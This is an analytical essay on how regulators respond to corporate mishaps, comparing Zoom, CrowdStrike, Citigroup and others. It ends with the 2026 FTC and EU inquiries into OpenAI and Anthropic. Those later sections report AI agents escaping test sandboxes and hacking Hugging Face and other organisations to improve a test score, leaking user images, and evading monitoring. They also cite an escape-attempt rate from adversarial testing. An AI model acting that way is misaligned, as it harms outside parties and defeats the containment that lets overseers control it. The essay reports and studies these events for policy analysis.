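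The settlement requires Zoom to run a full security programme, bans it from misrepresenting its privacy and security, and subjects the programme to independent assessments for 20 years. It requires no payment. The commissioners approved it three to two along party lines. The Republican majority thought the order would make Zoom put its users' privacy and security first, while the two Democrats, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected that it gave nothing to the customers Zoom had allegedly misled, according to LexBlog (2020).

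A problem that Zoom mostly fixed within weeks led to two decades of outside checks on something else. The checks seem proportionate because Zoom had made false claims and would probably have kept making them. Of the four companies that faced an inquiry, Zoom's case best supports using a mishap as a reason to investigate more broadly, because the search found misconduct that officials had missed.

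### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of attack. Early on 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update that made the Windows version look for a twenty-first piece of data where there were only twenty. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected machines could not start normally, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

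Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and some broadcasters went off the air. Outside estimates put the losses in the billions of dollars. The fault was as ordinary as the ChatGPT cache bug, but it did far too much harm to count as a small incident.

The CrowdStrike outage was a much better candidate for official attention, by Birkland's definition, than anything that happened to Zoom or OpenAI. It was sudden, nothing on this scale had happened before, it did obvious harm, and officials learned of it when everyone else did. Yet the official response was modest. A House subcommittee questioned a CrowdStrike executive, Adam Meyers, that September. Meyers apologised, and the members were mostly polite. The outage appears to have led to no fine against the company and no new American rule on how security firms test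 and release updates.

Within days, the Transportation Department opened an investigation into Delta Air Lines, which took longer than its rivals to recover from the CrowdStrike outage and cancelled about 7,000 flights. The department had a duty to protect Delta's passengers, and CrowdStrike had no comparable regulator.

Several things may explain CrowdStrike's easier treatment. Its customers were mainly businesses with contracts and lawyers, and Delta sued it for damages. The harm was spread over so many industries that no single group of victims formed to demand a law. The company admitted the fault quickly and published a technical account of it. No attacker was involved, so security agencies had nobody to pursue. News coverage also shifted quickly, because President Biden withdrew from the election two days later. Alexandrova's finding that crises compete for leaders' attention suggests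 that this mattered, but it can't explain why regulators with their own staff did not return to the subject in the autumn.

The legal explanation seems stronger to me than the rest, if such a ranking is possible from one case.

No American agency had an obvious charge to bring, because a bug in business software is not in itself a deceptive claim, a monopoly or a misuse of personal data.

In June 2025, CrowdStrike disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked it for information about the outage caused by its faulty update. They had also asked how it recorded revenue from certain customers, a subject with no apparent connection to the outage.

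### Industries with and without a standing supervisor

| Company | Direct harm | What officials already suspected | Reach beyond the mishap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | Damaged aircraft and cars, no injuries | A maintenance violation, in a 2023 case | The airline's compliance in general, and its growth | Closed in 2024 with no significant safety issues |
| Citigroup | Over $500 million out of the bank's hands for two years | Weak controls, over many years and several orders | Risk, data, compliance, managers' pay and acquisitions | $475 million in OCC penalties, 2020 orders still in force |
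| Ticketmaster | Lost tickets and hours of waiting | Breaches of the merger decree, and reportedly an open inquiry | Venues, concert promotion, fees and resale | States' jury verdict, with remedies and the federal settlement undecided |
| Zoom | Disrupted and abusive meetings | A 2019 complaint about its Apple software | Encryption claims and browser safeguards | Order with 20 years of assessments, no payment |
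| CrowdStrike | Millions of crashed computers, losses in the billions | Nothing publicly known | Later questions about revenue | No known fine or new rule over the outage |

The amount of harm does not predict the official response in these cases. CrowdStrike caused more damage than the other four companies combined but received the mildest response.

Supervision explains more, because regulators were already watching United and Citigroup before the mishaps. The FAA inspects airlines all the time, and the OCC's order to Citibank refers to an "Examiner-in-Charge", an official whose job is to watch that one bank. The mishaps made this scrutiny more intense and more public. The regulators could also act without first finding a law that the mishap had broken. The FAA reviewed United for six months and closed the review without accusing it of anything.

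The FTC has no inspectors at software companies, and without the intrusions it might never have investigated Zoom. It needed a charge that fit its law against deception, and it found one in Zoom's advertisements. The settlement then gave Zoom something like a supervisor, because outside assessors will check its security into the 2040s. Ticketmaster was already under partial oversight, since the Justice Department had a decree to enforce but did not examine the company's daily business.

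Citigroup's experience suggests that supervised companies do not face narrower inquiries after a mishap, even though their inspectors know them well and could go straight to the fault. Citigroup's regulators knew of many weaknesses, and when they acted in public they listed them all. They had pressed the bank in private for years while it went on making payments with software from 1997, so standing supervision does not guarantee that a company will fix a problem before it becomes embarrassing. Supervision probably does make it matter less which faults reach the newspapers, particularly in aviation, where staff report many faults confidentially.

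OpenAI in March 2023 was much more like Zoom than United. It had grown very quickly, nobody inspected it regularly, and officials had to fit their concerns into consumer protection and personal data laws. It is harder to tell whether any of these regulators used a mishap to pursue an older aim, because the order of events is not enough evidence.

### Cases chosen because an inquiry followed

This section covers United, Citigroup, Ticketmaster and Zoom because officials investigated them. These cases can show how an inquiry grows after a mishap, but not how often a mishap leads to one.

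Suppose a city has a thousand small restaurant kitchen fires in a year, each at a different restaurant. Forty of the restaurants had earlier complaints against them, and the fire department fully inspects eight of those. It also inspects two of the other 960. A reporter interviews the owners of all ten inspected restaurants, learns that eight had complaints on file, and writes that a restaurant with a complaint can expect an inspection after even a small fire. But 32 of the 40 restaurants with complaints were not inspected, and the chance of inspection across all the restaurants that had fires was one in a hundred. The reporter's facts are correct, but her conclusion is wrong because she interviewed only the owners of inspected restaurants.

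In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 and took several hours to reverse the entry, the *Financial Times* reported the following February. Citigroup told its regulators, and no money left the bank. The newspaper also reported that Citigroup had nearly made mistaken payments of $1 billion or more ten times in 2024. None of these near misses seems to have led to a new public order from regulators, though the bank was already under one.

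The same problem affects the column on what officials already suspected. Nearly every large company in a regulated industry has an old penalty or an unanswered complaint, so a researcher who knows that an inquiry took place can usually find an earlier suspicion. The 2023 letter to United, for example, looks like background because the FAA found no significant problem, but it would look important if the agency had found bad maintenance. To learn whether earlier suspicion makes an inquiry more likely, one would have to compare companies with and without such a record after similar mishaps.

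Adding CrowdStrike does not solve this, because it is a single case, chosen because it was famous and the response was surprisingly small. Hardly anybody remembers the typical mishap that led to no inquiry. Aviation is probably the best field in which to study this properly, because American authorities keep records of incidents whether or not anyone writes about them. A researcher could list every tyre, panel and engine cover that fell off an American airliner over ten years, then count how many of those airlines received a full FAA review.

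## The 2026 investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Over the next five months, the FTC, several American states and the European Commission all pursued OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Some of this scrutiny began before the break-in. In June, 42 states had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and FTC officials say their concerns also began before July.

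### The subpoena in June

The states' subpoena was first reported on Friday 12 June, days after OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public. The attorneys general wanted information on "a wide range of topics", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT had encouraged people who were thinking of suicide or crime, and critics' objections to OpenAI's use of health data and other personal information. Earlier that month, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI over two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly urged the people concerned to seek real-world support.

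None of these complaints involved a bug, a leak or an outage, so a developer as prominent as OpenAI can attract a broad inquiry without one. The 42 offices had probably been preparing the subpoena before OpenAI filed for its share sale, since they could hardly have agreed on it in a few days. The sale therefore probably does not explain the subpoena's date.

### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the company was testing the abilities of two models when they escaped the sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate tests from the outside world, and hacked Hugging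 Face.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes hundreds of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, working together to attack an outside company to improve their score on a cybersecurity test they were taking. The agents compromised parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

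Two days after the disclosure, people were already disputing whether OpenAI had played down or exaggerated the event. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports calls for more transparency and notes that the FBI declined to comment. Companies usually want a mishap to look small, but an AI developer may have mixed feelings, because a model that can break into another company is also very capable.

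Anthropic had a similar failure that summer. Its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event far better than the ChatGPT cache bug did. It was sudden and very unusual, harmed an identifiable company, and suggested that much worse could happen. It fits less well on one point, because Hugging Face and OpenAI knew about it before the public did. Official attention still followed quickly. By 1 August the European Commission was discussing cybersecurity with both developers, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), and 29 members of the House of Representatives later signed a letter to OpenAI.

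### A week of disclosures in September

In late September OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed further incidents. The main ones, according to Mills, were that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website, and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. OpenAI had by then paused the training of its most capable models, and it did not resume until 1 October. Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded that the company's review of its agents' actions was going more slowly than he wanted.

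On Saturday 26 September Axios published Mills's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. On Monday OpenAI halted the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety tests. The same day, according to Walker, Florida's attorney general cited the Axios report when requesting a temporary injunction against OpenAI over safeguards the state considered inadequate. On Tuesday a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On Wednesday the FTC confirmed it was investigating.

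Florida's request shows how an incident can feed an existing dispute. The state had sued in June over what a chatbot told two alleged gunmen. By September its attorney general could also cite thousands of episodes involving agents, many of them in internal tests that no ChatGPT user saw. Both are considered safety problems, but a company could fix either one without fixing the other. The figure of thousands came from unnamed sources, whom neither OpenAI nor the court could question, and it appeared in a legal filing two days after a news site published it.

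### Which of the incidents were small

Only some of the events of 2026 were small operational incidents, because several did real harm to outsiders and others were not faults.

| Event | Direct harm, as far as anyone has reported | Small operational incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Agents compromised another company's live systems | No |
| Claude's attacks during tests | Attacks on three outside organisations | Probably not |
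| Australian government website | A breach of a public body's site | Probably not |
| ChatGPT users' images | 53 images leaked online | Yes |
| Attempts on US government sites | Unsuccessful or unproven | Yes, though alarming |
| Misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it | None outside the test | No, because nothing in the company's operations failed |
| Halt to GPT-6.1 Astra | None | No, because it was a decision |

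Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. It was direct harm because Hugging Face had no part in the test, although nobody was hurt and outsiders can't easily quantify the damage. The Australian case and the three attacks by Claude count as direct harm for the same reason, though with less certainty, because the extent of the damage is less clear.

The leaked images are the closest parallel to the 2023 cache bug. Few images leaked, but the severity depends on what they showed, since one intimate photograph may harm its owner more than fifty ordinary ones.

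The attempts on US government sites show a weakness in measuring incidents by harm. A failed attack does little damage, so it ranks below an ordinary outage that stops people from working for an hour. Few officials would agree with that ranking, because they would ask what might have happened if the attack had worked, as members of Congress seem to have done with bird flu.

Most of the tens of thousands of incidents caused no known real-world harm, according to Axios's sources, but the investigations were still going on and might still find some. Some of the incidents were also not faults, because they happened in tests where developers deliberately try to make their models misbehave to find problems before release.

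The disclosure met Birkland's requirement that a focusing event be rare, although the episodes themselves had happened tens of thousands of times. They had built up for months inside the companies, and the public learned of them in a single number, two months after the Hugging Face breach had shown what such an episode could lead to. Without that breach, the 53 images would probably have been treated as another privacy bug.

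### What "tens of thousands" counts

The number of incidents is the number of test runs multiplied by the share of runs in which something goes wrong. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs on their models, or more. A developer that makes 500,000 runs and sees problems in 2% of them has 10,000 incidents. If its next model misbehaves half as often but the developer makes four times as many runs, the count doubles to 20,000 even though the model has improved.

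Suppose a small hospital swabs 200 surfaces a month for a dangerous bacterium and finds it on four of them. A larger hospital swabs 10,000 surfaces and finds it on fifty. The local paper reports that the large hospital has more than twelve times as many contaminated surfaces, which is true of the surfaces swabbed. But the rate is 2% at the small hospital and 0.5% at the large one. The infection nurse at the large hospital also takes 400 of her swabs from sink drains, where this bacterium often grows, and thirty of her fifty positive results come from there. That is a rate of 7.5% for drains. Other surfaces, such as bed rails and door handles, test positive about once in 480 swabs. A reader who applied the drain rate to all 10,000 swabs would expect 750 positive results, fifteen times the number she found.

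In the week of Mills's report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments, in which the model could not solve the task without escaping. The 1.5% figure therefore estimates how often the model tries to escape when that is the only way to succeed. The rate over all runs also depends on how many runs are of that kind and on how often the model tries to escape when it does not need to.

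Suppose that a developer makes 500,000 runs, of which 10,000 are adversarial tests like these, and that in the other 490,000 the model tries to escape once in every 10,000 runs. At Anthropic's rate of 1.5%, the adversarial tests produce 150 attempts. The other runs produce 49, for a total of about 200. Applying 1.5% to every run would give 7,500. The other numbers are hypothetical, and a higher rate in ordinary runs would narrow the gap.

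The rate in ordinary use may not be tiny. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do better on a cybersecurity test, and a model can be given a task it can't finish within the rules even if nobody planned it that way. The 1.5% rate from adversarial tests may also be too low for some situations, because it depends on how tempting the testers made their tasks. It therefore can't show whether the rate in ordinary use is high or low, which has to be measured directly.

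The 1.5% is hard to compare with the tens of thousands for other reasons too. The percentage covers one model and one kind of behaviour. The count covers at least two companies over several months and includes attempts to evade monitoring, the hijacking of websites, and other behaviour that evaluators might consider problematic. It also combines successful attempts with failures, and internal tests with real-world use. A stricter definition of an incident would produce a smaller count from the same events.

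The number of escape attempts still matters. If each attempt has some small chance of doing real damage, the expected damage grows with the number of attempts, so a developer that makes ten times as many runs takes ten times the risk unless it improves its containment. One attempt in July was enough to do real damage. But officials can't tell from the count whether models are becoming harder to control. They would need the rate of escape attempts on the same kinds of test, repeated on successive models.

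### The FTC's demands

The *New York Post* reported on 30 September that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, was preparing to demand documents and testimony from AI executives, and the agency confirmed its investigation the same day. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior official who described an industry-wide inquiry into dangers to consumers and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and METR would receive demands. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, sells no chatbot, but the FTC can send a civil investigative demand to an organization it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

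The day before, AI companies had signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves. President Trump had repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but had also said the government could use existing laws against AI companies that did harm. The FTC could therefore begin its inquiry under existing consumer law, without a change in the president's policy. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the inquiry the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI.

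Ferguson had suggested the previous week that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests end in hacks. Walker reports that he also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Both views give the chair a reason to want the companies' internal documents.

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on Wednesday 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. A person familiar with the demands told Curi that the FTC requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

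The requests for marketing and privacy documents go beyond the escapes but are easy to connect to them under consumer law. If a developer has told customers that its products are safe, an escape is evidence about whether that was true, and the FTC needs the advertisements to see what the developer said. The leaked images raise the same issue about promises of privacy. The 2023 demand leaked, so outsiders could compare each of its questions with the bug, but what they know about the contents of the new demands comes from one unnamed person's short description. The extra thirty pages may contain wider questions or only longer definitions.

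*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. OpenAI had used the same phrase to the state attorneys general in June. On the day of the FTC's demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit may have resulted from the June subpoena, and its subject is much closer to the June complaints than to the July breach.

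On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It also sent demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them, according to Curi. Anthropic was presenting its own share offering to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and had told them to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Axios wrote that the demand appeared to confirm this, since OpenAI's models had caused the worst incident and Anthropic's executives were the only ones the agency named. This is some evidence of disproportionate scrutiny, but the unnamed people may include OpenAI's executives. There was other friction between Anthropic and the administration, which in June had ordered the company, on national security grounds, to shut off two of its models to users abroad.

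### When the FTC's inquiry began

Whether the Hugging Face breach prompted the FTC's inquiry depends on when the inquiry started, and the reports of 30 September differ. Walker, writing for Axios, says it had been under way "for weeks" and began before OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, say the FTC launched it earlier in the year, before the OpenAI model escaped. Reuters gives no starting date, and the official it cites said only that Ferguson was concerned about the companies before the hack, which then made the matter more urgent. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the inquiry opened "this summer".

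All four accounts can be true if the FTC opened the inquiry between the start of June and the middle of July. That would be in the summer, earlier in the year and before the disclosure, when Ferguson already had concerns. "For weeks" is an odd way to describe more than ten weeks, but it isn't false. If the agency opened the inquiry in August, CBS and Reuters would be right and the other two wrong.

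Axios and Semafor, which published Capelouto and Gold's report, also differ slightly on when the inquiry began, which affects whether the breach could have prompted it. Axios puts the start before OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face reported its security incident in the week before that disclosure, so an inquiry that began that week could still have been a response to the breach. Semafor's version rules this out because it puts the launch before the escape itself.

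The agreement between the four reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all come from one conversation or one prepared answer. Three cite an FTC official or spokesperson, and all four appeared on the day the agency chose to confirm the inquiry. The FTC also had something to gain from an early start date, which made it look alert rather than as though it had waited for a disaster. A reporter could also easily turn "the chairman was already looking at these companies" into "the investigation had already begun", or the reverse.

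No public record shows when the FTC opened its investigation. The agency keeps its investigations private, and its ten-year resolution on AI lets it send demands without a new vote that would fix a date. "Open" may mean that staff lawyers had begun to read public documents. The first reported compulsory step came on 14 October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

The FTC was interested in OpenAI before the breach. It had sent the company a demand in 2023 and an order about chatbots and children in September 2025. The October demands covered the 2026 incidents. The inquiry probably began before 21 July, since two outlets say so and the other outlets' reports are compatible with that, but the evidence is thin.

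Even if the inquiry started early, its original subject would be unclear. In June the public argument about OpenAI concerned suicides, shootings and personal data. My guess is that the inquiry began with chatbots and consumers and that the FTC added the behaviour of agents after July, which would explain the consumer-law framing and the interest in marketing and privacy. The Justice Department's investigation of Ticketmaster similarly looked like a response to the failed presale but had reportedly begun before it. The reports would also fit an inquiry that was about rogue agents from the beginning, and only the FTC's own files could settle the question.

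### The European Commission

The European Commission was slower than the FTC to take formal steps, and its reported questions were narrower. It was in talks with both developers by 1 August, the day before it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In October it sent them requests for information. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by Stanciuc.

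In October, news reports said that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms (Euronews, relayed in Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In December, the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The word "investigation" can evidently mean anything from a letter to a formal proceeding, which is another reason for caution about the date on which the FTC "opened" its own.

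Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both escapes happened during testing, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act covered them. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could get around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

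If that argument holds, the Commission could examine how the two companies assess risks well before they release a model, which is a much broader subject than the escapes. Otherwise, it might have to ignore the most serious incident of the year and look for a fault in a product already on sale.

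## Telling a reactive inquiry from an opportunistic one

If the European Commission responds to two model escapes by examining how OpenAI and Anthropic assess risk in general, it may be following the evidence, since poor risk assessment could well have let the models out. It may also be taking up a subject it already wanted to examine. Outsiders who see only the Commission's questions can't easily tell which.

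Oversight is reactive when officials begin it because of an incident and ask about the incident's causes, including whether the same weakness exists elsewhere in the company. It is opportunistic when officials use an incident to pursue earlier or unrelated aims. Standing oversight consists of inspections and reports that would have happened without an incident.

An opportunistic official may be acting in good faith. An official who has worried for two years about children using chatbots, and who raises that concern after a data leak, is being opportunistic, as is one who uses the leak to hurt a company for criticising the president.

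One inquiry can be both reactive and opportunistic. Suppose a customer finds a piece of plastic in a bread roll, and a food inspector visits the bakery. She traces the plastic to a cracked scoop and checks the scoops at the two other branches, because one manager buys for all three. Then she asks for the night staff's contracts, because her department has wanted to look into agency labour in bakeries since the spring. Checking the scoops is reactive and asking for the contracts is opportunistic. But if a baker then mentions that the night staff noticed the crack weeks earlier and didn't know whom to tell because they changed every few days, the contracts start to look like part of the cause.

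An investigation is neither reactive nor opportunistic with respect to an incident if it was already under way when the incident happened and used nothing from it.

### What a small failure can reveal

The best argument for a broad inquiry is that officials can't see a company's controls, meaning the checks and habits that prevent faults or catch them early. A small failure is one of the few signs of weak controls that they can see. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to work out how strongly such a failure suggests weak controls.

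Take 1,000 firms, of which 20%, or 200, have weak controls. In a given year, a firm with weak controls has a 0.5 chance of an incident and a firm with strong controls has a 0.1 chance. About 100 of the weak firms and 80 of the 800 strong ones will have an incident. If an official knows only that a firm has had one, the chance that its controls are weak is

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%.

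The chance that the firm is weak has nearly tripled, and the calculation doesn't include the harm the incident did. A harmless bug can therefore be a good reason to look at the rest of a company. The increase depends on the ratio between the chance of an incident at a weak firm and the chance at a strong one, which is five to one here. If an incident were equally likely at both, the chance that the firm is weak would stay at 20%.

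Even with the five-to-one ratio, an agency that reviewed all 180 firms would find strong controls at 80 of them. The FAA's review of United Airlines may have been such a case.

The argument also applies only to controls whose weakness makes the incident more likely. A cache bug is some evidence of how carefully a company tests its software, and perhaps of how it protects data, but it is hardly evidence about age checks. The Garante did not need a bug to learn that ChatGPT had no age check, because anyone could have found that out by signing up.

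Fame weakens the inference further. Officials hear only about incidents that somebody notices and publicises, and people watch famous firms more closely. As the watching intensifies, the five-to-one ratio between weak and strong firms shrinks, because the weak firms' chance of a publicised incident nears 100% and can't rise much further, while the strong firms' chance keeps rising. If closer watching only doubled both chances, the ratio would stay the same and the inference would hold.

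Suppose the figures above describe one look at a firm, and that reporters, researchers and rivals take ten such looks at a famous one. The chance that at least one look turns something up is 99.9% if the firm's controls are weak and 65% if they are strong. News of an incident at the famous firm then raises the chance that its controls are weak from 20% to only about 28%. With thirty looks, that chance rises from 20% to only 21%, so the news is almost no evidence of weak controls.

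An official who knows both the number of incidents and the number of looks can still infer how strong a firm's controls are. If five of the ten looks found a fault, the chance that the firm has weak controls is about 98%. If exactly one did, the chance is below 1%, so that single incident is good evidence of *strong* controls. Real figures would be less extreme because looks are not independent, since one reporter's discovery sends others to the same place. Still, an official who hears about a fault at OpenAI should ask how many faults would have come to light at a well-run company under the same scrutiny. Nobody seems to have published an estimate.

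### Five tests

Weak controls can justify a wide inquiry, so breadth alone does not show that officials were opportunistic. Five questions help, though each can mislead.

One test is whether the inquiry, or its aims, existed before the incident. An inquiry that officials had already opened can't be a reaction. Older aims are weaker evidence of opportunism, because agencies have long-standing concerns about most large companies. Fortune (2024) explained that the FTC can use what it learned from its 2024 study of AI partnerships to open investigations or help existing ones. Prior interest in a leading AI developer is therefore nearly certain whether or not an inquiry is opportunistic. The evidence is stronger if officials already wanted the same specific measure, much as the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted its moratorium before it heard about the ChatGPT bug.

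An outsider can estimate what share of the demands concerns the incident by comparing the questions officials asked with those they would have needed to explain the fault. The comparison is rough, since one request for "all advertisements" may take a company longer to answer than twenty questions about a server. The share also depends on the law an agency enforces. An agency that must prove deception has to ask what the company promised, even if it is interested only in the fault.

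The most useful test for political targeting is whether officials treat rivals with similar incidents alike, because an official with a grudge against one company has no reason to pursue the others. The FTC's 2024 study is a good example of equal treatment, because all five companies received orders and none could easily complain of being singled out. Equal treatment is harder to judge after an incident, because no two incidents are quite alike, and a company with a worse one should expect closer questioning.

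A remedy that would have prevented the incident, or made another less likely, suggests that officials were trying to solve the problem that caused it. But the remedy comes last, often after years of negotiation, and it may address something else the inquiry found along the way.

What officials say can help show whether an inquiry is opportunistic. A hostile remark about the company is stronger evidence than a statement about protecting consumers, which any official would make. The judges in the Media Matters case relied partly on hostile remarks when they concluded that retaliation was likely. Officials with hostile motives usually know not to mention them, so a lack of such remarks proves little.

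### Nine inquiries

| Inquiry | Older than the incident? | Share about the incident | Rivals treated alike? | Does the remedy fit? | Officials' stated aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante and ChatGPT, 2023 | Inquiry no, aims unknown | Small, about 2% of the fine | Unknown | Mostly not | Named the bug as the origin, then listed four other concerns |
| FTC and OpenAI, 2023 | Inquiry unknown, interest in AI yes | Small | Unknown | No public remedy | To address reported harms, including exposed personal information |
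| Gottheimer's letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Most of its concerns, yes | One subject of four | Unknown | A letter can't impose one | National security |
| FAA and United, 2024 | Inquiry no, one older maintenance case | Unknown, but the review was wide | Unknown | None needed | Little beyond the result |
| Bank regulators and Citigroup, 2020 | Aims yes, for years | Small | Unknown | Largely | To correct long-standing weaknesses |
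| Justice Department and Ticketmaster, 2022 | Reportedly yes | None of the charges | No comparable rival | Not for the crash | To end a monopoly |
| FTC and Zoom, 2020 | Inquiry unknown, one 2019 complaint | None of the charges | Unknown | Partly | To protect users' privacy and security |
| FTC and AI developers, 2026 | Reportedly yes, on thin evidence | Large, as far as is known | Partly | None yet | To prevent harm to consumers |
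| European Commission and AI developers, 2026 | No sign of it | Nearly all, as far as is known | Yes, for OpenAI and Anthropic | None yet | To assess the companies' replies |

The Commission's requests come closest to a purely reactive inquiry, but they are also at the earliest stage, and the proceedings it is reportedly preparing could be much broader. The Garante began its inquiry because of the bug but asked mostly about other things, so its inquiry was largely opportunistic by the definition above. Its officials needn't have been waiting for an excuse, since they could have formed all four concerns in the ten days between the bug and the order, once the news had made them look closely at ChatGPT.

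An inquiry can be both reactive and opportunistic, as Citigroup's case shows. Its regulators had older aims, but the Revlon payment was an example of the weaknesses they had been complaining about, so the same remedies served to respond to the payment and to pursue those aims. If the Justice Department's case against Ticketmaster really began before the failed presale, it was neither a reaction to the presale nor an opportunistic use of it, although the senators who held a hearing afterwards were certainly using the presale's failure.

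Counting the answers does not settle whether an inquiry was reactive or opportunistic, because they concern different things. Timing and officials' words are evidence of motive, while the share of demands related to the incident and the fit of the remedy are evidence of scope. An inquiry can also go well beyond the incident because it found something worse. The largest gap in the evidence is the comparison with rivals. For six of the nine inquiries, nobody outside the agencies can say how they treated similar companies, which is what one would most want to know before accusing an official of targeting.

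### Ferguson on regulatory moats

Officials' statements matter most in the FTC's 2026 inquiry because the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has talked about AI companies' motives as well as their safety.

On 15 September 2026, two weeks before the FTC confirmed that inquiry, Ferguson spoke at Georgetown University. The week before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace of AI development and for an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing on such things. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson gave his view as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. If companies came to Washington for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency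 from challenge". He made the same charge in his remark about a regulatory "moat".

The economic argument behind the charge is sound, but it doesn't show that Amodei's concern about safety is insincere. If a safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year in staff and testing, that is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year and half of sales for one that sells $100 million. The large company may gain more from small rivals disappearing than it pays to comply. But a rule can protect incumbents and prevent accidents at the same time, and lawmakers can exempt small developers.

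Ferguson has also taken a hard line on the incidents themselves. Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, that he warned that responsibility for "rogue" AI lies with the people who operate it, not with the tool. Curi reports that Ferguson agrees that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems.

These positions have opposite implications. The incidents should worry the public less if the companies exaggerate the danger to win protection, and more if they have been careless with dangerous systems. A company could do both, so Ferguson can find support for one of his views whatever the companies' internal documents contain.

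His suspicion of a moat would make the inquiry opportunistic only if it shaped the questions. If the inquiry began before the Hugging Face breach in July, his September remarks can't explain why it began, though he may have thought the same in June. The remarks could have influenced the demands the agency sent on 14 October, but so far there is no evidence that they did. A request for the companies' correspondence about lobbying would be strong evidence of the older aim, but no report of the demands mentions one.

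### The argument over motives

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its opinions might expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It said that its public positions had already drawn criticism from influential political figures, and that officials might open investigations, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

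The filing does not name President Trump or his administration, but Trump had attacked Amodei in a September post, calling him a "perfect little angel". The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply chain risk.

A prospectus is weak evidence of targeting. Companies list every plausible risk in one because investors who lose money may sue over any the company left out. Anthropic was also describing what could happen, and it had good reason to present any later investigation as political. The list is more useful as a record of how many disputes the company had with the government before the FTC wrote to it. Any of these disputes could have given an official a motive, but none shows that an official acted on it.

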